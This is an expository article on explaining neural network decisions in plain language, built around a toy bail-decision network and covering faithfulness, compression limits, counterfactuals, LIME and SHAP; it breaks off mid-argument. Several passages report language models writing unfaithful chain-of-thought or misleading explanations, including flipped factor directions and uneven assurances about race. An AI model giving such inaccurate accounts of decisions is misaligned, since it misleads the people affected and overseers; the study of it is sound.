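# Plain-language explanations of decisions made by very large neural networks

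## What is a plain-language explanation of a neural network's decision?

A neural network is a computer program that turns an input into an output through long chains of simple arithmetic. Its designers choose the general form of the arithmetic, but the numbers in it are set by training, which automatically adjusts them over many examples until the outputs suit the task. Nobody writes down the rule that the finished network follows, so a person who wants to know why it produced some output can't look the rule up. A plain-language explanation is a statement of why the network produced that output, in words that someone with no technical training can follow.

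How much a plain-language explanation should contain depends on who is asking. *Flexible and Context-Specific AI Explainability* (Beaudouin, Bloch and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a semi-autonomous car that does not slow for a cyclist. Engineers investigating a crash need details of every subsystem, while the driver only needs to know that she has to act because the car has not recognised the cyclist. In a courtroom, the explanation might be for a defendant whom a judge must either jail or release until trial.

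### A network with nine parameters

Suppose the judge consults a very small network. It receives two facts about the defendant: x1 is the number of court dates he has missed, and x2 is 1 if he has a fixed address and 0 if he has none. From these it computes two intermediate numbers and then a score:

- h1 = max(0, x1 − 1.5·x2)
- h2 = max(0, 0.5·x1 + 0.5·x2 − 1)
- score = 2·h1 + h2 − 1

The expression max(0, …) keeps a number if it is positive and otherwise replaces it with 0. The output is "detain" if the score is above 0 and "release" otherwise.

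The fixed numbers in these formulas are the network's parameters. There are nine: 1, −1.5 and an added constant of 0 in the formula for h1; 0.5, 0.5 and −1 in the formula for h2; and 2, 1 and −1 in the score. These values are only illustrative; in a real network, training would have set them. They stay the same for every defendant. The values of h1 and h2 are activations, numbers the network computes internally while processing one input, and they change from case to case. Activations computed at the same stage, here h1 and h2, form a layer.

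Take a defendant with two missed dates and no address. Then h1 = max(0, 2 − 0) = 2, and h2 = max(0, 1 + 0 − 1) = 0. The score is 2·2 + 0 − 1 = 3, so the output is "detain". The same steps give the other cases:

| Missed dates | Fixed address | h1 | h2 | Score | Output |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | no | 0 | 0 | −1 | release |
| 0 | yes | 0 | 0 | −1 | release |
| 1 | no | 1 | 0 | 1 | detain |
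| 1 | yes | 0 | 0 | −1 | release |
| 2 | no | 2 | 0 | 3 | detain |
| 2 | yes | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | detain |
| 3 | no | 3 | 0.5 | 5.5 | detain |
| 3 | yes | 1.5 | 1 | 3 | detain |

This arithmetic is a complete account of how the network produced its output, and anyone can repeat it with a pencil. But a defendant who asks why he is in a cell and hears "2·2 + 0 − 1 = 3" could fairly complain that it doesn't answer his question. He probably wants to know whether missing two dates really makes him likely to miss the next one, and whether it matters that he was in hospital for one of them. The network has no input for hospital stays. He may also wonder why the address has a weight of 1.5 rather than 3, and answering that requires looking at how the network got its parameters. Beaudouin and colleagues distinguish explanations of the learning phase, which cover the training data and the goal of training,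 from explanations of the operating phase, which cover what the trained network did in one case.

### Four things that people call an explanation

Part of the difficulty is that people use "explanation" to mean at least four different things, so someone who asks for one can easily receive another.

One is an account of how the whole network works, which researchers call a global explanation. The small network detains anyone who has missed two or more dates, and anyone who has missed one and has no fixed address. That sentence is a global explanation, and it gives the right output for every row of the table. For larger systems, Beaudouin and colleagues suggest that a descriptive overview will often be enough, like a car's user manual, covering the system's purpose, data, accuracy and limits.

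An account of the mechanism reports the chain of internal computations that caused one particular output. It covers less than an overview but in more detail, and it can include things that no overview would reveal. For example, the defendant with two missed dates and a fixed address scores 0.5. His h1 adds 2·0.5 = 1 to the score and the constant −1 cancels it, so only h2 lifts him above zero. His h2 is positive only because he has an address; without the term 0.5·x2 it would be 0 and he would go home. The address helps him overall, since his score without it would be 3, but its effect through h2 raises his score enough to change the result. Nobody could establish that from the inputs and outputs alone, because a network with different internal steps could produce the same table.

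Often the person asking wants less than this, only the input factors that mattered, such as "your missed court dates and your lack of a fixed address". Beaudouin and colleagues report a proposal that a useful explanation of a single decision should answer at least one of three questions. Which factors mattered most? Would the outcome have been different if one particular factor had been different? If two people's cases look alike, why did they end differently? Feature attribution methods address the first question by giving each input factor a share of the responsibility, and counterfactual explanations address the second by stating what would have had to differ for the decision to change.

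A justification consists of reasons, which are considerations in human terms that count for or against a decision. An example is "He has missed two dates, people who miss court dates are more likely to miss another, and the law permits detention on that ground." Only the first clause corresponds to anything in the network. The others are claims about human behaviour and law that would be just as true or false if the network did not exist. The network's arithmetic can also be correct when the detention is unjustified, for example if a clerk enters two missed dates where the court record shows none.

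Technical terms do not reliably mark these differences. Beaudouin and colleagues use "explainability" and "interpretability" as synonyms, but note that some practitioners reserve "interpretability" for an expert's understanding of the whole system and "explainability" for telling an end user about one decision.

### Faithful and plausible

Any explanation can be judged by its faithfulness and its plausibility, which are easy to confuse. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) calls an explanation faithful if it accurately reflects the process that led to the model's output, and plausible if it is convincing to people. Definitions of plausibility vary a little. *Faithfulness vs. Plausibility* (2024) defines it as coherence with human reasoning, while *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) defines it as persuasiveness, which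 an explanation can have whether or not the model was correct.

The small network shows that an explanation can be persuasive without being faithful to how the network decides. Suppose an official tells the defendant with no address, "You missed a second court date. One could have been an accident, and with only one you would have gone home." This sounds sensible, mentions a fact the network did use, and resembles how a human magistrate might well reason. But it is false, because a defendant with one missed date and no address scores 1 and stays in jail. The line "2·2 + 0 − 1 = 3" is entirely faithful but would persuade hardly anyone. An explanation can be both faithful and persuasive, for instance: "You have missed two court dates. The network detains everyone who has missed two, and for a person without a fixed address one is enough."

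When there are only nine parameters, a reader can catch the official's mistake in a minute. Jacovi and Goldberg worry about a judge who cannot check an explanation this way. The judge sees a prediction that a person will reoffend, together with an explanation, and believes the explanation shows how the model reached the prediction. A plausible but unfaithful explanation may then be the worst possible outcome, because an obviously bad one would at least have made the judge cautious.

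Experiments with users can test whether an explanation is plausible, but Jacovi and Goldberg argue that they cannot test whether it is faithful, because anyone able to judge that would already understand the model and not need the explanation. They describe an imaginary system that marks the words in a text on which the model supposedly relied. The system marks random meaningful words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would learn to trust the model when meaningful words were marked, and their decisions would improve, even though the markings would not show which words the model had used.

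Sun (2026), in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, points out that nobody can observe a model's decision process directly, so researchers measure faithfulness with substitute tests, which each make their own assumptions and can give different results across tasks and models. One such test removes the words that an explanation marks as important and checks whether the model's confidence falls. When Sun compared three types of marked-text explanation, the type that did best on most measures showed a trade-off between performance on this test and agreement with the words that human annotators had marked. The conflict between the two qualities therefore occurs in real models as well as in invented examples.

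Faithfulness also comes in degrees. An explanation that is shorter than the computation must leave something out, so Jacovi and Goldberg think a strictly faithful one will probably never exist. They would prefer a standard for when an explanation is faithful enough for its use. The one-sentence rule for the small network tests this idea. It predicts every output correctly but omits the path on which a fixed address counts towards detention. The defendant may not care about that omission, but an auditor checking whether the network is sound probably should.

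### From nine parameters to billions

Large networks run on arithmetic of much the same kind. *Reliability Under Randomness* (2026) gives the standard formula for one of the main components of a transformer, the design behind current language models:

FFN(x) = W2 · ReLU(W1 · x)

W1 and W2 are tables of parameters, and ReLU means max(0, …). If W1 has the rows (1, −1.5) and (0.5, 0.5) and W2 has the row (2, 1), adding the constants gives the small network above. Many recent models use a smoother function in place of max(0, …), but the structure is similar. A transformer has dozens of layers, each containing this component and an attention step, which lets activations at earlier points in a text affect those at later points.

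A language model reads and writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It converts each token of its input into a list of numbers and passes the lists through its layers. The last layer produces a score for every token in the model's vocabulary. The program picks one of the high-scoring tokens, adds it to the text and runs the network again to get the next token.

"Very large" has no official cutoff. *K2-Horizon* (2026), a report from the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence, describes six models that range from 0.9 billion parameters, for use on phones, to 375 billion. Meta's Muse Spark Open has 816 billion, according to Mint's *Meta wants to challenge China’s AI dominance*. The French company Mistral has released a model with a trillion, according to Stanciuc's *Mistral releases open weights for its 1 trillion-parameter Large 4 model* (2026). Xinhua's *China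 Focus* (2026) gives 2.8 trillion for Moonshot AI's Kimi K3, at that time the largest model whose parameters anyone could download. Every parameter of these models can be inspected, just as in the small network, so secrecy is not the obstacle to explaining them.

Many of the largest models are mixtures of experts, which use only some of their parameters to process each token. Each layer holds many parallel sub-networks ("experts"), and, as *Data Scarcity and Model Sparsity* (2026) explains, a component called a router scores them for each token and applies only the top few. In most layers of the largest *K2-Horizon* model, the router picks 8 of 192 experts, and one further expert is always on. About 24 billion of some 376 billion parameters, or around 6%, therefore take part in processing any one token, excluding the tables that convert tokens into numbers and back. But the selection changes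 from token to token, so an explanation of a decision about a long document cannot simply ignore the 94% that are inactive for any one token.

In a hypothetical case, the judge replaces the small network with a language model of 70 billion parameters. The model reads a 10,000-token case file containing the charge, the defendant's record of court appearances, notes on his housing and a letter from his employer, and it recommends detention. It has the same dimensions as the 70-billion-parameter model in *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), which, unlike a mixture of experts, uses all its parameters for every token. That model has 80 layers and represents each token as a list of 8,192 numbers. Its tokens average 3.94 characters of English, so the file would contain about 39,000 characters, or some 6,500 words.

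For each of the 10,000 tokens, each of the model's 80 layers passes on a list of 8,192 activations. These lists alone contain about 6.6 billion activations. Each parameter is used in roughly one multiplication per token, so the model does about 700 trillion multiplications, compared with six in the small network. A printout of all this would be a complete account of the recommendation in the same sense that "2·2 + 0 − 1 = 3" was, but it would be too long for anyone to read.

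The large network differs in more than size. The small network had two named inputs, whereas in the case file the missed dates are a few tokens among thousands, perhaps in several documents, and none of the 6.6 billion activations is labelled. It is also harder to explain where the parameters came from. Models of this type spend most of their training predicting the next token, and *K2-Horizon* reports using 15.1 trillion tokens of web text, code, mathematics and scientific literature at this stage for its largest model. Explaining why a parameter has its value would mean going back to that material, very little of which concerns bail.

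The judge would still have plenty of explanations. Sun studies three common forms: highlighted passages of the input, free text, and a chain of thought, which is reasoning that the model writes out before its answer. The recommendation might arrive with two sentences of free text: "The defendant has failed to appear twice. He has no stable residence." Both statements are in the file, and any judge would accept them as relevant. They may also be what produced the recommendation. But it may instead have depended on the defendant's postcode or a phrase in the police report, and the model may have added the two sentences because text of this kind usually contains them. The judge cannot tell which happened by reading the sentences, however carefully. A chain of thought would not settle the matter either. *State over Tokens* (2025) notes that such text can set out a valid path to an answer without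 being the computation that the model performed.

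## Can billions of parameters be summarised in a few sentences?

A neural network may be too large for any short text to describe truthfully, so a judge who distrusts the two-sentence explanation that came with a model's recommendation may not be able to get a better one of the same length. Timothy Lillicrap and Konrad Kording made an early version of this argument in 2019. They noted that a programmer can define a network that learns to recognise objects in fewer than 100 lines of code, but after training it has millions of parameters, which hold what it has learned about many kinds of object. The architecture, the training data and the learning rule may all have short descriptions, even if no description of the trained network is short enough for a person to read.

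Applied to the bail model, the argument needs four premises:

1. The network's behaviour depends on information that training stored in its parameters.
2. No text of a few sentences can hold that information.
3. People can only take in a short explanation.
4. A faithful explanation must contain all the information on which the network's behaviour depends.

Together, these claims imply that no explanation of the network is both readable and faithful. Nobody seriously disputes that the parameters shape the behaviour. There is also evidence that readers can take in only so much. Sarkar (2022), in *Is explainable AI a race against model complexity?*, cites repeated findings that too much information overwhelms users and undermines the explanation. It is much easier to question how far the information resists compression and whether a faithful explanation needs all of it.

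### Counting the bits

Developers commonly store each parameter as 16 bits (a bit is a single 0 or 1), so 70 billion parameters take up 1.12 trillion bits. A 200-word explanation has about 1,200 characters, or roughly 10,000 bits at the 8 bits per character used for plain text. The parameters are therefore more than 100 million times as long as the explanation. There are also far fewer texts of that length than possible settings of the parameters, so most settings cannot have a 200-word text of their own.

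By the same count, the small network's nine parameters take 144 bits, as much as 18 characters of text. The one-sentence rule that gives all the network's outputs correctly takes about 980 bits as plain text, nearly seven times as many. Almost anyone would still rather have the sentence, because a short description can be unreadable.

Parameters can also be redundant. In the small network, doubling the parameters in the formula for h1 and halving h1's weight in the score changes no defendant's score. Larger networks show redundancy too. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) describes "grokking", in which a network that seems only to have memorised its training examples suddenly starts to handle new ones. The network's minimum description length, roughly the fewest bits needed to describe it, typically falls at that point, although it has as many parameters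 as before.

*On Simplicity and Complexity in the Brave New World of Large-Scale Neuroscience* (2015) describes an artificial network of 5,000 neurons whose activity stays within six dimensions, so six numbers specify its whole state at any moment. But that network is linear, with no equivalent of max(0, …), and the simple pattern of its connections confines its activity to those few dimensions. A language model may not compress nearly as well.

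Redundancy alone probably doesn't make a complete summary possible. If 99% of the bail model's bits were redundant, about 11 billion would remain, still more than a million times as many as the 200 words contain.

Lillicrap and Kording's contrast suggests describing the network by its origin, as "this architecture, trained by this rule on this data". That description is short only because it refers to the data without including it. Sarkar estimates that a thousand people reading eight hours a day would need nearly four years to get through the training text of GPT-3, a language model from 2020. GPT-3 learned from about 500 billion tokens. The largest K2-Horizon model learned from 15.1 trillion, which would take the same readers about 120 years. An account of the training also wouldn't tell the defendant which parts of his file mattered.

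### What the impossibility theorems prove

*The Limits of AI Explainability* (Rao, 2025) makes the argument precise using Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest computer program that computes a given function. This measure ignores redundant parameters because the shortest program would leave them out. No general method can calculate it, so nobody knows its value for a large language model.

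Let K(f) be the complexity of a network f and K(g) that of an explanation g. Rao's central theorem is that if K(g) < K(f) − c, where c is a constant that depends only on the choice of programming language, then f and g give different outputs for at least one input. If they agreed on every input, the program for g would also compute f, so K(f) could be no larger than K(g), which contradicts the assumption.

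This is close to true by definition, and it relies on a narrow meaning of "explanation". For Rao, an explanation is a simpler function that imitates the outputs of the whole network. Two sentences about one defendant are not such a function. The one-sentence rule for the small network is, and it matches the network's outputs completely, even though it omits the path on which an address counts towards detention. Rao's measure therefore concerns what a network outputs, whereas faithfulness in Jacovi and Goldberg's sense concerns how the network produces those outputs.

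The theorem also guarantees only that the explanation and the model disagree on at least one input. A simple rule could match the bail model on every case file any court has ever seen and fail on one absurd, invented file. This weakens Rao's conclusion for regulators that no framework can combine unrestricted AI capabilities, explanations humans can interpret and negligible error. The proof measures error on the worst possible input. Rao also defines an average error over the inputs that occur in practice, and a simple explanation might do very well by that measure.

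Rao shows that explaining the network only for inputs close to one case is never harder than explaining it for all inputs. Rao also claims that these local explanations can stay very short as the neighbourhood around the case grows, but the proof has a gap. It works for neighbourhoods so small that the output barely changes, because the explanation can then simply state that output. For larger neighbourhoods, the proof splits the inputs into many pieces with different outputs but does not count the bits needed to store them.

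Suzuki and Wang (2026), in *Fundamental Limitation in Explaining AI*, bring in how well the system performs and how complicated its task is. Leaving out small terms and averaging over the cases that the system meets, their result is:

log perplexity + length of explanation ≥ complexity of the correct output, given the input

Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text, so lower is better. The explanation must be completely faithful, meaning that a suitable program could use it to calculate the model's output probabilities for any input, to any desired precision. The right-hand side is the length of the shortest program that turns the input into the correct output.

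The inequality makes sense in terms of compression. Anyone who has the explanation can recompute the model's predictions, and then needs only a correction to get the right output. The better the model predicts, the shorter the correction. The explanation and correction together describe the right output, so their combined length can't be less than that of its shortest description.

A system that performs well on a complex task cannot have an explanation that is both short and completely faithful. Suzuki and Wang conclude that designers should give up complete faithfulness and explain only the parts of a system's behaviour that matter for its use. Their theorem applies to every type of explanation, whereas an earlier one they cite covers only feature attribution.

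This argument has little force for the bail recommendation alone. "Detain" or "release" is a single bit, and describing it never takes more than one bit plus a fixed overhead, however complicated the file. The inequality therefore sets a minimum explanation length close to zero. The minimum can be much higher for a chatbot whose correct replies run to several pages.

### Finding an explanation that exists

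Even if a short explanation exists, a computer may need impossibly long to find it. Barceló, Monet and colleagues (2020), in *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity*, study this for models with yes/no inputs and a yes/no output. The small network is not quite of that form, since missed dates are a number, but it can illustrate their three main questions:

- **Minimum change.** How few inputs would have to differ for the output to change? For a defendant with one missed date and no address, changing the address is enough.
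- **Minimum sufficient reason.** What is the smallest set of inputs that settles the output, whatever the others are? For the defendant with two missed dates and no address, it is the missed dates alone. ("Reason" here just means a set of inputs.)
- **Counting.** With some inputs fixed, how many of the possible cases get a certain output? Of the four defendants in the table with no address, the network detains three.

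They also consider the simpler task of checking whether a proposed sufficient reason really is sufficient. To compare these tasks they use standard classes of problem:

- PTIME contains problems that a computer can solve in a number of steps that grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size, such as its square or cube.
- NP contains yes/no problems for which a computer can quickly check a proposed proof of "yes". If someone claims that changing three inputs flips the output, one run of the model confirms it.
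- coNP contains yes/no problems for which a computer can quickly check a proof of "no". One counterexample shows that a reason is not sufficient.
- Σ₂ᵖ contains problems that would fall into NP if the computer could also get instant answers to any NP question.
- #P contains the counting versions of NP problems, which ask how many solutions there are.

A problem is "complete" for a class if it belongs to the class and is at least as hard as every other problem in it. Most theorists believe that complete problems for the last four classes have no PTIME solution, but nobody has proved it. The results compare multilayer networks with two simpler models, decision trees (flowcharts of questions about the inputs) and perceptrons (which compare a single weighted sum with a threshold).

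| Task | Decision tree | Perceptron | Multilayer network |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Minimum change | PTIME | PTIME | NP-complete |
| Minimum sufficient reason | NP-complete | PTIME | Σ₂ᵖ-complete |
| Checking a sufficient reason | PTIME | PTIME | coNP-complete |
| Counting | PTIME | #P-complete | #P-complete |

Suppose a multilayer network has 100 yes/no inputs and someone proposes five of them as a sufficient reason for its decision. Checking this by brute force means trying every combination of the other 95, about 4 × 10²⁸ cases. Theorists believe that no method avoids this kind of growth for every network.

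The multilayer results hold because such networks can implement logic gates. The expression max(0, 1 − x) is a NOT gate, since it turns 1 into 0 and 0 into 1. The expression max(0, x1 + x2 − 1) is an AND gate, since for inputs of 0 or 1 it outputs 1 only when both are 1. Anyone can combine these gates into a network that encodes a difficult logical puzzle, and a general method for explaining networks would have to solve that puzzle.

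But these results describe the worst network in each class. A trained network, such as a bail model, isn't built to encode a puzzle, so questions about it may be far easier to answer. Barceló and colleagues acknowledge this limitation, and one of their results shows how much it can matter. Exact counting is #P-complete even for a perceptron, yet a fast method can approximate the count as closely as desired. Under standard assumptions, no such method exists for multilayer networks, but this too is a worst-case result.

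The difficulty already appears in networks with a few layers, so it does not depend on having billions of parameters, but depth seems to make it worse. Barceló and colleagues use parameterized complexity, which treats one quantity in a problem (here the number of changes allowed) separately from the problem's overall size. On this finer scale, they find the minimum-change question easier for networks with 6 layers than for networks with 36. The result relies on an unproved assumption about the complexity classes involved and a limit on the precision of the networks' parameters.

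An explanation is also harder to check if it must hold for every case. Checking whether certain inputs determine a perceptron's output for one defendant can be done in polynomial time. *Local vs. Global Interpretability* (2024) proves that checking whether they determine it for every defendant is coNP-hard, meaning at least as hard as every problem in coNP.

All of these tasks concern inputs and outputs. Another approach is to look inside the network for a circuit, a part that performs some function by itself. For the defendant with two missed dates and no address, the path from x1 through h1 to the score gives the right answer of 3 without the rest of the network. Researchers search for circuits in the hope that large networks might also work through small ones, as Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025) describe in *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*.

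The number of candidates grows very quickly. The small network's six connections have 64 possible subsets, while 300 connections have more than 10⁹⁰. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) reports an experiment on small two-input networks that learned simple logic gates. Even there, the researchers could not test every circuit, so they searched only those that left out more than 30% of the network's components.

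In *Resource demands of an implementationist approach to cognition*, Adolfi and van Rooij (2023) prove that understanding a system through its circuits remains hard even after other obstacles are gone, and show that approximation does not remove the difficulty. Researchers have still found some circuits in practice, which is consistent with a proof that no efficient method will always succeed.

### A race with model size

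Sarkar describes explanation as lossy compression. People can absorb only so much, so an explanation stays about the same length as the model grows and has to leave out more. Replacing the 70-billion-parameter model with one the size of Kimi K3, which has 2.8 trillion parameters, would make the ratio between model and explanation 40 times larger. Sarkar expects that explanations may never keep up with the growth of models. The reasoning about the ratio is sound, but it treats the parameter count as a measure of how much needs explaining. Some networks become simpler during training, which suggests that the count can overstate this.

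*Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (2023) is more hopeful. Cells and genes must also have seemed incomprehensible to the first people who studied them, and biologists now understand them well enough to intervene. The paper states as a belief, not a result, that researchers could fully interpret neural networks with comparable effort. Even if that is right, a full account of a network might fill many textbooks, as biology does.

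Sarkar thinks losing the race would matter less than it seems, partly because people can use a model before anyone can explain it. Most uses are also mundane, and people rarely want an explanation for a film recommendation. These reasons apply less to bail hearings, and Sarkar lists predicting reoffending among the applications where errors have serious consequences and explanation is key.

Sarkar's comparison with human explanations is more useful for the court. An explanation at the right level of detail can leave out nearly everything and still be true. If an employee arrives late and says that his bus never came and he had to walk, his manager will be satisfied without hearing what his neurons did. Sarkar cites research showing that people select a few causes from a very large number, and that they explain why something happened instead of an implied alternative, which here is arriving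 on time. Similarly, engineers can model the flow of a liquid with equations that ignore its individual particles.

### Questions with short true answers

Suppose the defence lawyer asks whether the model would still have recommended detention if the housing notes had recorded a fixed address. A clerk can find out by changing the notes, running the model again and comparing its scores for "detain" and "release". A larger model needs more computation for this run, but the answer is still a single word, yes or no.

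"Did his postcode matter?" is less precise because it does not specify the alternative. Testing one other postcode takes one run, and testing every postcode in the country takes many more, but the result could still be as short as "No other postcode would have changed the recommendation." That would be true only of this file, with everything else in it unchanged.

"Two missed dates were enough, whatever else the file contained" is just as short but much harder to establish, because it covers every possible file, including one with a hospital letter explaining both absences. Testing a million files that all lead to detention would not prove it, because a single untested file that leads to release would disprove it.

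A short explanation of how the model decides in general will probably be approximate. It can still be true if it includes its error rate, for example "The model recommends detention for people with two missed court dates, and this rule matched its output in 93 of 100 test files." A defendant could reasonably ask whether the rule matches the model's output in his own case.

Some decisions may not have a few main factors. Thousands of tokens might each have moved the score slightly, with no small group of them determining the result. "No small set of facts decided this" would then be a short and true answer, but it might not help the defendant much.

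## Can a decision be explained without opening the network?

A clerk can learn something about a bail model's decision without seeing its parameters, by editing the housing notes in a case file and running the model again. Several popular explanation methods do little more than vary the inputs systematically and record the outputs. They work on networks of any size, including those whose owners keep the parameters secret.

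### The nearest case with a different decision

*Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability* (Freiesleben, Meding and König, 2026) defines a counterfactual as an input that is as close as possible to the real one but gets a different decision. Most methods for producing counterfactual explanations search by rules of thumb, so the close input they find may not be the closest.

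The small network gives the defendant with two missed dates and no fixed address a score of 3 and detains him. An official could truthfully tell him either of two things:

- "If you had missed no court dates, you would have gone home."
- "If you had missed only one and had a fixed address, you would have gone home."

Together, the two changes bring the score down to −1. An address alone would have left it at 0.5, and one fewer missed date would have left it at 1, so neither change alone would have got him out.

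The programmer's choice of distance measure determines which of the two counterfactuals is closer. "No missed dates" changes only one input, so it is closer if distance means the number of changes. If distance is measured in a straight line, one missed date with an address is closer, at about 1.4 units instead of 2. If the official mentions only the missed dates, the defendant won't know that his housing counted.

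### A simple copy of the network

LIME (Local Interpretable Model-Agnostic Explanations) explains a decision with the weights of a linear regression that approximates the network on similar inputs. It generates inputs near the real one, runs each through the network and fits the regression to the network's outputs.

For the same defendant, the program might use the six cases with one, two or three missed dates, each with and without an address. If all six count equally, the best fit is:

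score ≈ 2.1 · (missed dates) − 2.3 · (fixed address) − 1.1

Here an address has slightly more effect than one missed date. With a wider sample of zero to four missed dates, the weights become 2.0 and −1.9, and a missed date has slightly more effect. Both fits are correct. They differ because the network's response is not a straight line, so its average slope depends on which cases the program includes.

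### Shares of the score

Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a team's winnings among its players. In an explanation, the inputs are the players and the winnings are the difference between this defendant's score and a baseline case's score. SHAP is a family of methods for calculating or approximating these values. According to *Fairness in Explainable AI Narratives* (Van den Bulck, Goethals and Martens, 2026), it has become the dominant approach to explaining decisions based on tables of data.

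The share of input i is:

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! · (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] · [ f(S and i) − f(S) ]

There are n inputs, and the sum runs over every set S of the inputs other than i, including the empty set. |S| is the number of inputs in S, and 3! means 3·2·1. The score f(S) is computed with the inputs in S set to the defendant's values and all others set to the baseline's, so the second bracket is the effect of switching input i to the defendant's value. The first bracket is the proportion of all possible orders in which exactly the inputs in S come before i. The share of input i is therefore the average effect of switching it, over every order of switching.

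With two inputs there are only two orders. Take a baseline of no missed dates and a fixed address, which scores −1:

- Switching the missed dates first raises the score from −1 to 0.5, and then removing the address raises it to 3. The effects are 1.5 and 2.5.
- Removing the address first leaves the score at −1, and then switching the missed dates raises it to 3. The effects are 0 and 4.

The missed dates get (1.5 + 4)/2 = 2.75 and the address gets (2.5 + 0)/2 = 1.25. Together they make up the whole difference of 4. A baseline of one missed date and a fixed address also scores −1, but the same calculation gives a different answer:

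| Baseline | Share of missed dates | Share of address | Main factor |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No missed dates, fixed address | 2.75 | 1.25 | Missed dates |
| One missed date, fixed address | 1.75 | 2.25 | Address |

The network and the defendant are the same in both rows. Both baselines are reasonable, because a defendant can sensibly ask why he did worse than someone with a perfect record or someone with a single lapse. But an official who says "the main factor was your missed court dates" should also name the baseline, because a different one could change which factor is the main one.

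### From two inputs to a case file

A case file given to a language model is not already divided into separate inputs, so someone has to decide whether the units are words, sentences or whole documents. A program can then delete each unit in turn, run the model again and record how much the gap between its scores for "detain" and "release" changes.

Deleting one passage at a time can miss repeated facts. Suppose the police report and the court record both mention the missed dates, and either mention is enough for detention. Deleting only one leaves the recommendation unchanged, so each looks irrelevant, although deleting both would change it. Shapley values handle this better because they cover combinations of passages, and here they would give each mention half the credit. But calculating them exactly requires a run for every combination, and a file with 200 passages has about 1.6 × 10⁶⁰,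 so the program has to estimate the shares from a sample. A file of six documents, each treated as one unit, has only 64 combinations.

Altered files can also be unlike anything the model would normally read. If the clerk deletes the sentence about a hostel, the next one may still begin "He lost his place there in March". If he changes "no fixed address" to a street address, the employer's letter may still mention the hostel. The model may be reacting to the gap or the contradiction. A second language model could rewrite the whole file consistently, but it might change other details, and the clerk couldn't tell which change affected the decision.

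A missing passage isn't necessarily neutral either. The model might treat a file with no housing notes like the file of someone with no housing. Kamalov (2026), in *Faithful Explanations under Missing Modalities in Multimodal Dementia Prognosis*, measured a related problem in a network that predicts dementia from six kinds of patient data. When a scan or other test was unavailable, the network received and responded to a stand-in, such as the average value for other patients. Across five ways of dealing with the gaps, 12% to 23% of the total credit for the predictions went to tests whose results the network had never received. When four of the six kinds of data were missing, the share rose to between 28% and 45%.

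The baseline mattered here too. When Kamalov filled in missing test results with average values and used the same averages as the baseline, the missing tests received no credit because the filled-in values matched the baseline. With a baseline drawn from real patients, the same approach gave the missing tests 17.8% of the credit.

One possible remedy is to train a language model to cope with gaps. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) describes a model from Guide Labs that is trained to reconstruct text with words blanked out, so it has learned to treat a blank as a place with no information. This training seems likely to help with unnatural text, but a court can't add it to a model that someone else has already trained. It may also be only a partial remedy. Two of Kamalov's approaches trained the network with random gaps and still gave absent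 data between 13% and 20% of the credit, depending on the baseline.

### Turning the numbers into sentences

A defendant who receives "missed dates +2.75, address +1.25" still has no explanation in ordinary words. TalkToModel, an early system, let people type questions about a prediction and ran explanation methods to answer them. More recent systems prompt a language model to turn a table of SHAP values into a short account for the person concerned.

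A language model that turns a table of SHAP values into prose can introduce errors, which researchers can measure by checking the text against the table. Van den Bulck and colleagues had five language models write explanations for people who had received unfavourable decisions about credit, promotion, schooling or law school admission. The decisions came from random forests, which combine many decision trees. Each language model received the person's details and the three factors with the largest SHAP values. The researchers then checked whether its explanation gave the right values, said correctly whether each factor helped or hurt, and put the factors in the right order.

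| Narrating model | Values correct | Direction correct | Order correct |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 98.9% | 98.6% | 92.4% |
| GPT-4.1 | 99.8% | 94.4% | 90.6% |
| Mistral Large | 95.0% | 89.7% | 80.5% |
| GPT-4o mini | 95.5% | 71.2% | 72.5% |
| Ministral 14B | 92.9% | 76.2% | 72.8% |

Most errors of direction presented a factor that had helped the person as a reason for the refusal. In the promotion data, one to five years of work experience always counted in an employee's favour. GPT-4o mini presented it as a disadvantage in 37 of 39 cases, apparently because people usually expect more experience to be better. A reader without the table would find that believable. More women than men had one to five years of experience, so the error affected women more. The model gave the right direction for the most important factor to 70% of men but only 37% of women.

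The two most accurate models showed no significant differences of this kind between groups. But when Claude Sonnet 4.6 knew the race of law school applicants, it assured 38% of non-white applicants that traits such as race had played no part, compared with 12% of white applicants. These assurances took up space in a text of limited length, and the explanations that contained them mentioned fewer of the applicant's other details.

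A program can check such texts before anyone reads them. In *An Agentic Approach to Generating XAI-Narratives* (2026), a second language model extracts each factor's rank, direction and value, compares them with the SHAP table and reports mismatches for correction.

Checking works better for some claims than for others. Kamalov collected 51,200 narratives about dementia predictions, many of which stated whether obtaining a missing test would change the result. Without checks, 27% to 41% of those statements were correct. Checking each one against the prediction network's behaviour raised this to 69% for three small open models and 99.9% for Claude Sonnet 5.5. But for the open models, claims about which way a factor pushed the prediction were no more accurate after checking, because the automatic checker missed most of the errors. A bail explanation should probably never rely on a language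 model's guess for a sentence such as "a letter from the hospital would have made no difference" when a clerk can test it by adding a letter and running the bail model.

Accurate prose may not help readers much either. In *Quality Without Usefulness* (2026), Lukassen, Herrmann and colleagues tested narratives about household energy forecasts on two language models in place of human readers. The narratives did not improve the models' accuracy on any of five tasks, such as estimating how far off a forecast was, but they raised the models' reported confidence. In a control experiment, the researchers traced this increase to the presence of extra text, regardless of its content. People may react differently from the models, so the result is mainly a reason to test narratives on people.

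All these accuracy figures measure how closely the prose matches the attribution table. If the table is misleading, prose that matches it perfectly will be misleading in the same way.

### What a share can't predict

Suppose the defendant wants to know whether one fewer missed date would have lowered his score. He can't safely infer that it would have from the positive share for missed dates. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that inferences of this kind can be no better than guessing.

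Their theorem covers attribution methods that are both complete and linear, such as SHAP. A method is complete if the shares it gives the inputs add up to the difference between the score and the average baseline score. It is linear if each input gets the share it would have had alone whenever the network just adds up separate effects of its inputs.

The main idea needs only one input. Imagine two networks that look at nothing except the number of missed dates:

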